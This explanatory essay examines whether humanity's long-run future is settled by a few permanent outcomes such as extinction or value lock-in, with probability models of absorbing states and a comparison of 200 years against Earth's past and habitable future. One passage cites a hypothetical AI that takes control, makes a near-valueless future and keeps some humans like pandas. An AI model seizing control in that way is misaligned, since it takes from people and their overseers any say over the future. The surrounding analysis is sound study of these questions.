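# Is humanity's long-run future settled by a few permanent outcomes, and does it matter that 200 years is short in geological time?

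## What does it mean for a few outcomes to dominate the long-run future?

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes, where "far" can mean millions of years. Many of its defenders also think that how the far future goes depends mainly on whether humanity goes extinct or enters some other permanent condition, such as rule by one fixed set of values. They think most other events make no lasting difference that anyone could foresee. Some writers add that even if the decisive event is 200 years away, the wait is tiny compared with the Earth's 4.5 billion years. This point about timing depends on the claim about permanent outcomes, which combines several claims.

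Humanity can recover from a war, but not from extinction. The Thirty Years' War killed several million people in central Europe between 1618 and 1648 and emptied whole districts of Germany, but the population recovered within about a century. If a disease had killed every human being in 1618, there would be no people today or in a million years.

In one way the effects of the Thirty Years' War never faded. It changed who met whom and therefore who was born, so probably nobody alive today would exist without it. But nobody in 1618 could have said whether this would make the distant future better or worse. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reject the idea that the actual effects of our actions die away, but find it much more plausible that the *expected* differences between our options do. They call this second idea the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept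 it for some decisions but reject it for the question of how a whole society should spend its resources. An effect can "wash out" in this sense even though the world may look quite different because of it.

### Extinction, catastrophe and states that last

Extinction here means the end of the human species with no descendants or successors that continue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that *Homo sapiens* could also disappear by turning into something sufficiently different, but that would not be extinction in this sense.

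An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Humans could survive an existential catastrophe, although people often use these terms as if they were about human extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that takes control, makes a future of almost no value, and conserves some humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Humans could also die out without an existential catastrophe, if another species on Earth later built a flourishing civilisation.

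*"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* describes a civilisation that continues indefinitely in roughly the form it has had for the last few hundred years. Humanity avoids extinction, collapse and tyranny, but never becomes what it could have been. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe is debatable, because humanity may have lost its potential or may merely never use it.

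Greaves and MacAskill define what it means for a condition of the world to last. They start with the set S of all possible states of the world at a single moment, each described in full detail. History traces a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, once the path enters A, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. The limiting case is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, where the chance of ever leaving is zero.

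The non-existence of humanity is a persistent state on this definition, because humans are extremely unlikely to evolve a second time. The existence of humanity is one too, if the species can be expected to last a very long time. But the non-existence of the dodo also qualifies, and describing the world in finer detail would add endless others. A claim that a *few* persistent states settle the future therefore has to be about broad ones that bear on something important: whether there is a civilisation at all, who holds power in it, and what they want.

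### Lock-in

The remaining term, lock-in, refers to an event, while "persistent state" refers to a condition. Later writers rely on the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). A feature of civilisation is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and if a much smaller set of possibilities still has a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would meet this definition, as would a moment when many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and made global coordination permanently impossible.

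The uncertainty that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind is more objective than our own. It is roughly the odds that an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations similar to this one. The observer knows far more than any human does, but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as matters of chance. If the uncertainty were ours instead, astronomers who found that an asteroid was going to miss the Earth would have caused a lock-in just by looking.

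Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had defined lock-in differently, as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Whether this definition applies depends on whose ability to make the change is meant. A ruler might be able to abolish the state religion tomorrow, but have a character that makes it all but certain that he never will. Change is then possible for the ruler but impossible for everyone else. It is even harder to say whether change is possible when the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. A definition in terms of probability avoids this problem because it depends only on how likely the change is. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, also favours probability, on the grounds that powerful people who could change society but won't are among the central cases that the word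 ought to cover.

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the definition fails to distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first guess from a thoughtful one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it still could. The definition also makes lock-in a matter of degree, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "lock-in" more narrowly, for entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or into that state's basin of attraction, the region from which civilisation slides into it.

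### How long is permanent?

Nothing physical lasts forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that even the most stable institution they can imagine could end if it met a more powerful alien civilisation, if usable resources ran out, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts, or if something disrupted the universe as a whole, which standard cosmology does not predict. They still count an outcome as lock-in if it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is, even if aliens end it after a billion years.

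A claim that an outcome is permanent has to specify a time horizon. Suppose that a regime has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in any given year, so its expected lifetime is a million years. The chance that it still stands after T years is (1 − 0.000001)^T, or about 90 per cent after 100,000 years, 37 per cent after a million, and less than one in 20,000 after ten million. The regime is effectively permanent over 100,000 years, the horizon Bostrom adopts when he discusses extinction, but it would almost certainly last for only a small fraction of the billion years or so for which the Earth may stay habitable.

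A world that is permanent in one respect can still change a great deal in others. A persistent state is defined as a set, and the world can keep changing within that set indefinitely. A civilisation might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Or an institution might be changeable only through democratic votes and moral reflection, so that its rules could change every year but the way of changing them never would. Forethought gives an example in which even the lasting feature is hard to identify. Either the United States or China might become the dominant world power after the arrival of superintelligent AI. The form of government might later change dramatically in either case, but which country became dominant could still affect the value of the whole future.

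### Three things "dominate" can mean

A few outcomes might dominate the long-run future in the sense that, far enough ahead, most of the probability lies in them. If someone could sample possible histories at the million-year mark, nearly all would be in one of a handful of persistent states. We can call this concentration.

Leverage is the claim that what people do now affects the far future mainly by changing which persistent state the world reaches. Greaves and MacAskill base their case on this claim. Suppose there are two persistent states, G and B, with average values V(G) and V(B), and the world will end up in one of them. An action that moves a probability of Δp from B to G raises expected value by Δp × (V(G) − V(B)). This gain does not fade over time, because both states are persistent by definition.

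The claim about stakes is that most of the difference in value between better and worse futures might depend on which state humanity ends up in, and comparatively little on what happens within that state. In statistical terms, the variance of value across all possible futures is the variance between the averages of the states plus the average variance within them. The claim is that the variance between states makes up most of the total.

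These are easy to run together, and each can be true while the other two are false:

- *Concentration alone.* Humanity is almost certain to be extinct within a million years, whatever anyone does. All the probability ends up in a single state, but no action changes which state that is, and any difference in value between possible histories comes from how well people lived beforehand.
- *Leverage alone.* There is a 99 per cent chance that history never settles down and that everything we do washes out in the churn. There is a 1 per cent chance of a permanent world regime, which people today could make more or less likely. Their predictable influence on the far future runs entirely through the regime, although it will probably never exist. And if the unsettled futures range evenly in value from 0 to 100 while the regime is worth 40, more than 99 per cent of the variance lies among the unsettled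 futures.
- *Stakes alone.* History almost certainly stays unsettled, but its ups and downs average out, so that nearly every such future is worth about 50. In rare cases a far stronger alien civilisation arrives and either destroys everything (value 0) or shares its wealth (value 1,000). Nearly all the variance is between those two endings and the rest. Nobody now can affect whether the aliens come or what they are like, so any lasting influence people do have lies elsewhere.

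The argument for acting on the dominance claim requires both that people can affect which persistent state occurs (leverage) and that it matters which one does (stakes). It is less essential that a few outcomes hold most of the probability (concentration), because even a small chance of a persistent state may be enough reason to act when the other two conditions hold.

Whether the stakes lie between states also depends on how the states are defined. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which advanced bioweapons carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If extinction scores 0 and survival without the government scores 100, refusing the government has an expected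 value of 99 and forming it has a value of 95. Someone who considered only "extinct" and "not extinct" would form the government, which is the worse option. Using only those two outcomes is safe only if surviving futures hardly differ in value. That condition is close to the thesis called Dichotomy, which holds that almost all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, whatever we do.

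### Four families of future

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. In the extinction family, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, advanced civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. This requires an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everybody. In the plateau family, technological development levels off, either near where it is now (which he finds implausible at a time of such rapid change) or somewhat higher. In the posthumanity family, technological or economic development reaches a level that would radically change the human condition, whether or not anybody alters human biology.

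He expects collapse and plateau to become less likely over longer periods, because each requires civilisation to stay within a narrow range of conditions, and it has more chances to leave that range as time passes. A plateau is somewhat more likely to last than a pattern of collapse, since a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might prevent change. The cumulative probabilities of extinction and of posthumanity only rise with time, although extinction is permanent and a posthuman civilisation could fall back to a less advanced state.

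So the classification gives some support to concentration. It gives much less support to stakes, because Bostrom sorts futures by their level of development, not by how good they are. Posthumanity includes both the best futures anyone has described and some of the worst, so even if we knew humanity was headed there, we would know very little about how good its future would be.

### Five rival claims

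*AGI and Lock-in* opens with another list, which is more useful here because it is about what determines the future and when:

- A) Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- B) Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and turn it towards maximal reproduction.
- C) Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
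- D) What intelligent beings choose will stay deeply uncertain, and at no point will the next thousand years be predictable.
- E) Societies can stabilise many of their features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that what happens early on decides the outcome.

If A, B or C is true as stated, the future is basically determined already. Concentration is then at its most extreme, and no one can change the final outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend E and tie it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think D is unlikely, but grant that one could reasonably argue for the end-points in A, B or C.

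Which of these the dominance claim needs depends on how many permanent outcomes are meant to be on the list. If extinction is the only one, it is enough that extinction is avoidable and that survival has a very different value from extinction. The claim then holds whether survivors all converge on the same higher goal, as in C, or remain unpredictable for ever, as in D. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term "persistence skepticism" for the view that the effects of everything short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade. A person who holds this view can still believe that one permanent outcome, extinction, matters enormously.

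If the list includes permanent values or permanent governments, as it does in most of the recent literature, something like E has to be true. But E fits badly with the words "a few", because it refers to many different shapes. Getting from many to few would require showing either that the shapes fall into a small number of kinds, with most of the difference in value lying between the kinds, or that a handful of them are far more probable than the rest. E supports neither, because *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible and much less about what is likely.

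## How short are 200 years beside the past and future of the Earth?

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so 200 years is about 4.4 parts in 100 million of its age. If we compress the planet's history into a single year, the last 200 years take up 1.4 seconds. Some accounts, such as Science News' *How hot can Earth get?*, date the Earth's beginning to 4.6 billion years ago, which changes these figures by only about 2 per cent.

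Bostrom uses the same compressed year in *The Future of Humanity*. In his version, *Homo sapiens* evolved less than 12 minutes ago, farming began a little over a minute ago, and the Industrial Revolution took place less than two seconds ago. His figure for our species is too low because it assumes that *Homo sapiens* is 100,000 years old, although he gives about 200,000 elsewhere in the essay. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a fossil from Ethiopia that is about 195,000 years old and one from Morocco, which may have had a more primitive braincase, that is about 315,000 years old. Those dates make our species between 23 and 37 minutes old in the compressed year.

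| | Years | If the Earth's age were one year |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the Earth | 4.5 billion | 1 year |
| Since the oldest undisputed fossils | 3.5 billion | 9 months |
| Since the start of the Cambrian, when complex life began to evolve faster | 542 million | 44 days |
| Since the first *Homo sapiens* | 195,000 to 315,000 | 23 to 37 minutes |
| Since the first farming | 10,000 | 70 seconds |
| Since the start of industry | about 250 | 1.8 seconds |
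| The span in question | 200 | 1.4 seconds |
| Average lifespan of a mammal species | 1 to 2.3 million | 2 to 4.5 hours |
| Until the Earth is uninhabitable | 1 to 2 billion | 3 to 5 months |

The range for mammals reflects different samples of fossils. A table by the palaeontologist David Raup, reprinted in *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* (2012), gives the average mammal species a lifespan of a million years, compared with 11 million for invertebrates. The higher figure for mammals, 2.3 million, comes from more than 3,000 fossil species of North American mammals, according to *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* (2019). The figures for hominins, our own relatives, are a little lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, though *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million.

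Fossil data fit fairly well with a constant risk of extinction. Under a constant risk, a species that has survived so far can expect to last as many more years as a brand-new one, so we don't need to subtract the 300,000 years that humans have already had. A typical mammal in our position would have one to two million years ahead of it, and 200 years would be one part in 5,000 to 10,000 of that.

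### How long will the Earth stay habitable?

The Sun will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years, but it brightens steadily long before then, and plants may overheat or starve for lack of carbon dioxide. Rain carries carbon dioxide out of the air and reacts with silicate rock, and the carbon ends up on the sea floor as carbonate. If warmth speeds up this weathering, it will remove more and more carbon dioxide as the Sun brightens, keeping the planet cool but leaving plants with too little to live on.

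Most researchers have expected land plants to die out eventually from a lack of carbon dioxide. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) lists a dozen earlier estimates of how much longer land plants will survive. The first, from 1982, was 100 million years, and later ones range from 500 million to 1.3 billion years.

Animals also need oxygen, which Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) studied in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*. They ran a model of the Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times, starting 600 million years ago, with different values for the uncertain quantities each time. They kept the 4,787 runs that roughly matched today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, with a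 standard deviation of 0.14 billion. Oxygen falls abruptly, dropping below 10 per cent of its present level only about 30 million years before it drops below 1 per cent.

Graham and colleagues dispute an assumption behind nearly all of this work. In earlier models, weathering speeds up by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 to 20 degrees of warming. Recent data suggest that the same increase takes 30 to 40 degrees. Ozaki and Reinhard used a range of about 8 to 22 degrees, so their margin of error does not include the newer values. If weathering responds this weakly to warming, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises for a while, because dwindling plants put less of it into the soil, where it helps to dissolve rock. Land plants then last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and die of heat. Oxygen would presumably last longer too, since its collapse depends heavily on falling carbon dioxide.

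The upper end of that range requires plants that can live at 65°C. The evidence for this is a grass that grows in geothermal ground, and it survives such temperatures only with the help of a virus-infected fungus. If plants can only survive up to the traditional limit of 50°C, they may die out a few hundred million years sooner.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model to examine two extreme cases. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level, the Earth becomes too hot for most land plants after 1.68 billion years and for all of them after 1.87 billion. If weathering holds the temperature steady instead, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the level at which plants are usually assumed to starve, after 1.35 billion years. Cacti and some water plants might survive until it falls to 1 part per million, after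 1.84 billion years, but Haqq-Misra and Wolf call this limit tentative because nobody has tested it in the laboratory. They also point out that the simpler climate models in earlier studies are mostly derived from one another and seem to overstate the warming. The agreement among those studies was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

The oceans are another source of doubt. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) notes that most estimates have the biosphere ending before the Earth loses its water. But in one three-dimensional model, the oceans start to boil away after only 1.1 billion years, compared with about 2.2 billion in the model family that Haqq-Misra and Wolf use.

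These disagreements hardly matter for the comparison with 200 years. There are more than 5 million periods of 200 years in 1.08 billion years, and about 9 million in 1.86 billion. Even the low estimate from 1982 allows half a million. All of these dates apply only if nobody intervenes. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, moving the Earth to a wider orbit and removing mass from the Sun, any of which might keep the planet habitable for longer.

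### What does "sudden" mean in the rock record?

Geologists describe some events as sudden even though they lasted far longer than recorded history. At the time of the worst mass extinction, 252 million years ago, eruptions in Siberia had already gone on for 300,000 years and were not over, according to Scientific American's *What Ancient Mass Extinctions Tell Us about the Future*. Life took roughly ten million years to recover. The eruptions that accompanied another great extinction, at the end of the Triassic period, came in pulses over 600,000 years, which is a little over an hour if Earth's history is compressed into a year.

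The warming 56 million years ago was faster. Volcanic activity probably triggered a release of methane and carbon dioxide that raised atmospheric carbon dioxide by at least 500 parts per million. Eelco Rohling, in Oxford University Press' *Why urgent action is needed to avoid centuries of global warming*, calls it the most dramatic natural event of the past 66 million years. The oceans and climate took about 200,000 years to recover, which is a thousand times as long as 200 years. Yet humans have recently emitted carbon about ten times as fast as it was released then.

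Scientific American also cites an estimate that, at the present rate of species loss, humans could match the great extinctions within 300 to 12,000 years, which it calls "downright subliminal" by geological standards. Two hundred years is shorter than the low end of that range, and too short to show up in most dates for ancient events. The date of the Moroccan fossil, for example, has a margin of error of 34,000 years either way.

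A brief event can still have major effects. The asteroid that struck Yucatán 66 million years ago did its first damage within hours, perhaps followed by decades of cold and darkness, and the large dinosaurs never came back. An earlier impact left a crater 62 miles wide at Manicouagan in Quebec but seems to have had very little effect on life. Both impacts were over almost at once, so their brevity can't explain why their effects were so different.

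### What do people use the comparison for?

The comparison supports several arguments, but the age of the Earth isn't really the right measure for any of them. Whether 200 years is a long wait depends on how much future comes afterwards, and whether we have much experience of something depends on how long it has been going on. The 4.5 billion years make the point vivid, but it would be much the same if the Earth had formed recently and still had a billion years to go.

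On a geological timescale, "within 200 years" counts as soon. Suppose one person expects a cure for ageing by 2050 and another expects it in 2250. The difference matters a great deal to a pension fund. But if the cure is permanent, both people expect it to be available for almost all of the next million years. Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical new technologies will ever arrive whether they doubt the technology itself or only the date: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" He compares the future to a journey in which we may have no idea where a traveller will be after one hour, but still be confident that she will have reached her destination after five.

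Bostrom supports this with his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is right, a technology arriving 200 years earlier or later doesn't change whether people will have it in the far future, but it could change what they do with it. Bostrom grants that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and cultures in place when they do. Both can change a great deal in 200 years, so the date can be ignored only if the same thing would happen whenever the technology came.

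The comparison also makes a 200-year delay look minor. A civilisation with a billion good years ahead of it loses one part in five million of them by starting 200 years late, if time is all it loses. This assumes that it will survive to use those years. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent every year, indefinitely, humanity could expect to last only about another century, and the chance of extinction before a 200-year wait was over would be 87 per cent.

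The shortness of 200 years makes a risk that high harder to rule out, because it means we have little experience of industrial civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use humanity's survival so far to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). A rate that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years fits poorly with the fact that it did. Excluding such rates puts the natural risk below about 1 in 87,000 a year. Only survivors can make this calculation, which might bias it, but in their simplest model of that bias the limit always rises by less than a factor of two.

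If we apply the same formula to the roughly 250 years of industry, the ceiling is about 1 in 109 a year. A risk at that level would add up to an 84 per cent chance of extinction over the next two centuries. The track record is too short to exclude a risk that high, but this is no evidence that the risk is anywhere near it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't extend to dangers our ancestors never faced.

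Finally, the comparison makes it surprising that any particular 200 years would be decisive. If one decisive event were equally likely to happen at any time in the next billion years, the chance of it happening in the next 200 would be one in five million. The shorter the period, the stronger the evidence needed to show that the event will happen within it. Anyone who argues both that 200 years is almost nothing and that the long-run future will be settled in that time therefore needs strong evidence for the second claim. Whether such evidence exists is a separate question.

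But the figure of one in five million comes from assuming that all dates are equally likely, and we can't tell from the length of the window whether that is true. Suppose instead that a permanent event has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year until it happens. Then it has an 18 per cent chance of happening in the next 200 years, which is almost a million times higher than one in five million, though the window is the same length. Any later period of 200 years is less likely to contain the event, because it may already have happened by then.

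Counting in years also leaves out how many people live through them. Geneticists commonly take a human generation to be 25 to 28 years, as in *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations*, so 200 years is seven or eight generations. A population of 10 billion, the figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) assume in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, would live a total of 2 trillion person-years in that time.

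The past also looks different when measured in years of human life. Bostrom gives the human population as about 5 million 10,000 years ago, 200 million in the year 1, a billion in 1835 and 6.6 billion when he was writing, around 2007. If numbers grew at a steady rate between those dates and never exceeded 5 million before farming, the 172 years after 1835 contain at least 15 per cent of all the years that human beings have lived, though they are less than a thousandth of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

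## Why would history end up in a permanent state at all?

An event can be unlikely in every century and still be almost certain to happen eventually. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this as a key reason to expect permanence. If a society has some fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to end up in one over a long enough time.

An absorbing state is one that the world can enter but never leave. Let h be the chance that the world enters one in a single period, given that it hasn't already. The chance of staying outside all such states is 1 − h for one period, (1 − h)² for two, and (1 − h)^t for t periods. If h stays fixed at any value above zero, that chance approaches zero as t grows.

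Suppose, for illustration, that each century has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.2 per cent chance of a permanent lock-in. Then h is 0.3 per cent a century.

| Time from now | Still open | Extinct | Locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 years | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| 100,000 years | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| 1 million years | almost 0% | 33% | 67% |

Only 0.6 per cent of histories have settled after 200 years, but half have settled after about 23,000 years and 95 per cent after 100,000. After a million years, fewer than one in 10 trillion is still unsettled.

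Of the histories that settle, a third end in extinction and two thirds in lock-in, because a history that settles in any given century has a 0.1 in 0.3 chance of settling by extinction. This division depends only on the ratio of the two hazards, so if both were ten times larger, it would stay the same and the world would reach it about ten times sooner.

Changing the final division therefore requires changing the ratio, and only part of the effect of a temporary change lasts. Halving the extinction hazard permanently would cut extinction's final share from 33 to 20 per cent. Halving it for one century would prevent extinction during that century in 0.05 per cent of histories, but humanity would go extinct later in a third of those, so extinction's final share would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points.

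The one-to-two division also assumes that lock-in is as permanent as extinction. Suppose instead that every locked-in regime has a one-in-a-million chance of falling each year, after which history is open again. Humanity could then go extinct after any of these falls, but it could never recover from extinction. Over very long periods, most of the probability ends up in whichever state is hardest to leave, and after ten million years humanity is extinct in about 97 per cent of histories.

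If the chance of entering a permanent state is the same every century, it can be tiny and the argument still holds. The Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and over that time a chance of one in 14 million per century would lead half of all possible histories into a permanent state.

The decisive event can matter to people now even if it is far off, as Christiano (2014) argued in *We can probably influence the far future*, a post on his blog Rational Altruist. If we have a good chance of someday being able to influence the long term predictably, then building up our capacity to do so, for example by investing, already has a predictable long-term effect. But that capacity has to survive until someone can use it. With the hazards in the table, an investor would have an even chance of waiting more than 23,000 years for the decisive event, far longer than any fund has ever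 lasted.

### What if the chances shrink?

The argument fails if the hazard falls fast enough. Suppose h is 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and keeps halving. The chance of never entering a permanent state is then the product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 0.81.

This is because the chance of ever being absorbed can't be greater than the sum of the hazards. Here the sum is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 per cent. A constant hazard adds the same amount every century, so its sum grows without limit. In general, absorption is certain in the long run if the sum of the hazards grows without limit, and not certain if the sum stays finite (as long as no single century makes absorption certain by itself).

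History can be certain to reach a permanent state and still take a very long time to do so. Suppose h, the chance that a still-open history enters a permanent state, is 10 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, which makes a permanent state certain eventually. Yet 37 per cent of histories are still open after a million years, and 19 per cent after a billion. The Earth may become uninhabitable before history reaches a permanent state.

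In some models the hazard rises instead. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) treats a civilisation as finished once anyone uses a civilisation-ending technology. If the number of actors who could do so is constant, a civilisation might have an even chance of lasting 600 years. If that number grows by 1 per cent a year, the same civilisation has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which AI speeds up economic growth and nobody works to reduce existential risk. In one version, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises steadily as consumption grows exponentially. In another, it rises towards a ceiling. The sum of the hazards grows without limit in both versions, but only because of what the modellers assumed, and nobody has measured how these hazards change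 over time.

Many longtermists expect the risk of extinction to fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a limited period of danger. But if the risk then stayed constant, extinction would still be certain eventually. Even at 0.001 per cent a century, the chance of extinction within seven million years would be about 50 per cent. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk keeps falling indefinitely.

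Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that many permanent states don't seem too unlikely today, and that if they ever became permanently very unlikely, this would suggest that something had already stabilised. For example, a world constitution might have made it impossible for anyone to seize total power. On their definition of lock-in, the 81 per cent of histories that escape absorption would then have locked in their openness to change. This saves the conclusion but weakens it, because a "permanent state" can now be a civilisation whose religions, governments and tastes keep changing for a billion years, and whose only fixed feature is a barrier to making anything else permanent.

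There is also a reason to doubt that the chance of lock-in per century would keep falling. A society that opposes lock-in can change its mind later, as Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century"*, and it gets more chances to do so over time. A few years under a government that favours lock-in, by contrast, might be enough to make it permanent. This asymmetry doesn't tell us how the chance per century changes, because a society that opposed lock-in could also spend its time making the switch harder.

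A government could also last forever if its risk of falling shrinks fast enough. Forethought calls it "lock-in escape velocity" when a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. If its chance of falling is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, it has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. So a temporary state could become permanent without anyone making it permanent at a particular moment.

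### Could civilisation collapse and recover for ever?

Bostrom observes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either come to rest in one of them or start repeating itself. He doesn't think the universe repeats itself, since it began a finite time ago and its entropy keeps increasing. But human history might still repeat itself on a smaller scale, with advanced civilisations rising and falling for as long as there are people.

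Past collapses have all been local, and other societies carried on from where the failed ones stopped. Bostrom therefore imagines a global collapse. He finds it hard to think of one that people would survive but could never rebuild from, so he supposes that they do rebuild. For collapse and rebuilding to repeat forever, the cause has to leave survivors every time. It also can't be bad luck that affects only some civilisations, or a problem that an advanced civilisation could realistically solve, because sooner or later one of them would escape the cycle. Bostrom concludes that an endless cycle would need a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", like a thermostat that keeps civilisation between two levels.

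One theory he describes, Joseph Tainter's, has some of the right features. In Tainter's account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding bureaucracies, infrastructure and armies. Each addition eventually brings less benefit than the last, and societies that don't scale back in time collapse. The pressure would ease after a collapse, because a simpler society has less to maintain, and build up again during the recovery. But the theory allows for societies that do scale back, and if one global civilisation learned to do this reliably, the cycle would end.

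Bostrom's argument is strong against cycles that never end but much weaker against cycles that last a long time. If each cycle takes 10,000 years and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in extinction or in a lasting civilisation, the pattern will last 10 million years on average, several times the average lifespan of a mammal species. Bostrom allows for many millennia of cycles. He adds that, as with absorption in general, the pattern is certain to break eventually unless the chance of breaking it falls towards zero fast enough. A cycle that did go on for ever would also count as a permanent state.

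### Could civilisation stay near where it is now?

Bostrom argues against a plateau near today's level by pointing to how fast things are changing. If the world economy kept growing as it had in the half-century before he wrote, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100.

Rapid growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because it has to stop. Bostrom puts the doubling time of the world economy at about 20 years. At that rate, the economy would double 500 times in ten thousand years and grow by a factor of about 10^150, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth at this pace must therefore end within ten thousand years, a very short period in geological time, though the level at which it will end is uncertain. Bostrom also reports the historian Vaclav Smil's view that the most innovative decade in history was the 1880s. If Smil is right, the fastest change may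 already have happened.

Technology might also advance well beyond today's level and then stop before it radically changed the human condition. Bostrom thinks the laws of physics would not stop it, because they permit a posthuman civilisation. If people could divide the work into feasible steps, difficulty would only delay progress. Progress could stop if the systems needed were so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. But this barrier would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and he considers that unlikely.

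Bostrom's claim about difficulty depends on how long each step takes. If the first step took a century and each later one took twice as long as the one before, humanity would complete only 23 steps in a billion years. A goal 30 steps away would be out of reach on Earth, even if every step were feasible. Bostrom says he isn't concerned with timescales at this point in the argument, but they matter for a claim about the next billion years.

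Humanity might also choose to stop developing. Bostrom replies that a ban on further development would have to overcome the momentum of science, cover every country and underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might take worldwide surveillance or mind control, which could transform human life so much that the result would no longer be a plateau. But a regime that overcame these obstacles would be a clear case of lock-in. A permanent plateau is an alternative to extinction and posthumanity, but it would also be a way for history to settle.

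### Could change or competition keep the future open?

One reason to doubt that civilisation will settle into a permanent state is that it never has. People keep having new ideas, each generation differs from the last, and no ruling order has lasted. Forethought answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot.

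The roulette comparison shows that constant movement can end, but the ball stops because of friction, and history would need a similar cause to settle. Forethought suggests that mortality, unreliable successors and new inventions have caused much of the upheaval so far, and that advanced technology could remove all of these causes, though whether it could do so in practice is a separate question. A permanent outcome could be certain even if nobody can predict which one, just as a roulette ball is certain to stop but nobody can predict the slot. Tarsney notes in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that many people are sceptical of longtermism because they doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of present choices over thousands or millions of years. Even if they are right, unpredictability alone is no evidence that history will stay open.

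*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, argues that long life doesn't produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software has no fixed lifespan either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also expects aliens to challenge any lasting ruler of the Earth in roughly a billion years.

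If Hanson is right that permanent values are impossible, the hazard of lock-in in the illustrative table would be zero, but the 0.1 per cent hazard of extinction would remain. History would then always settle in extinction, with an even chance of this happening within about 69,000 years. The future would stay open only if the extinction hazard also kept falling, and anyone who thinks lock-in is impossible needs some reason to expect that.

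Competition might settle the future while preventing anyone from controlling it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent such a future, and that it is hard to see how anything could prevent it without at least one of these.

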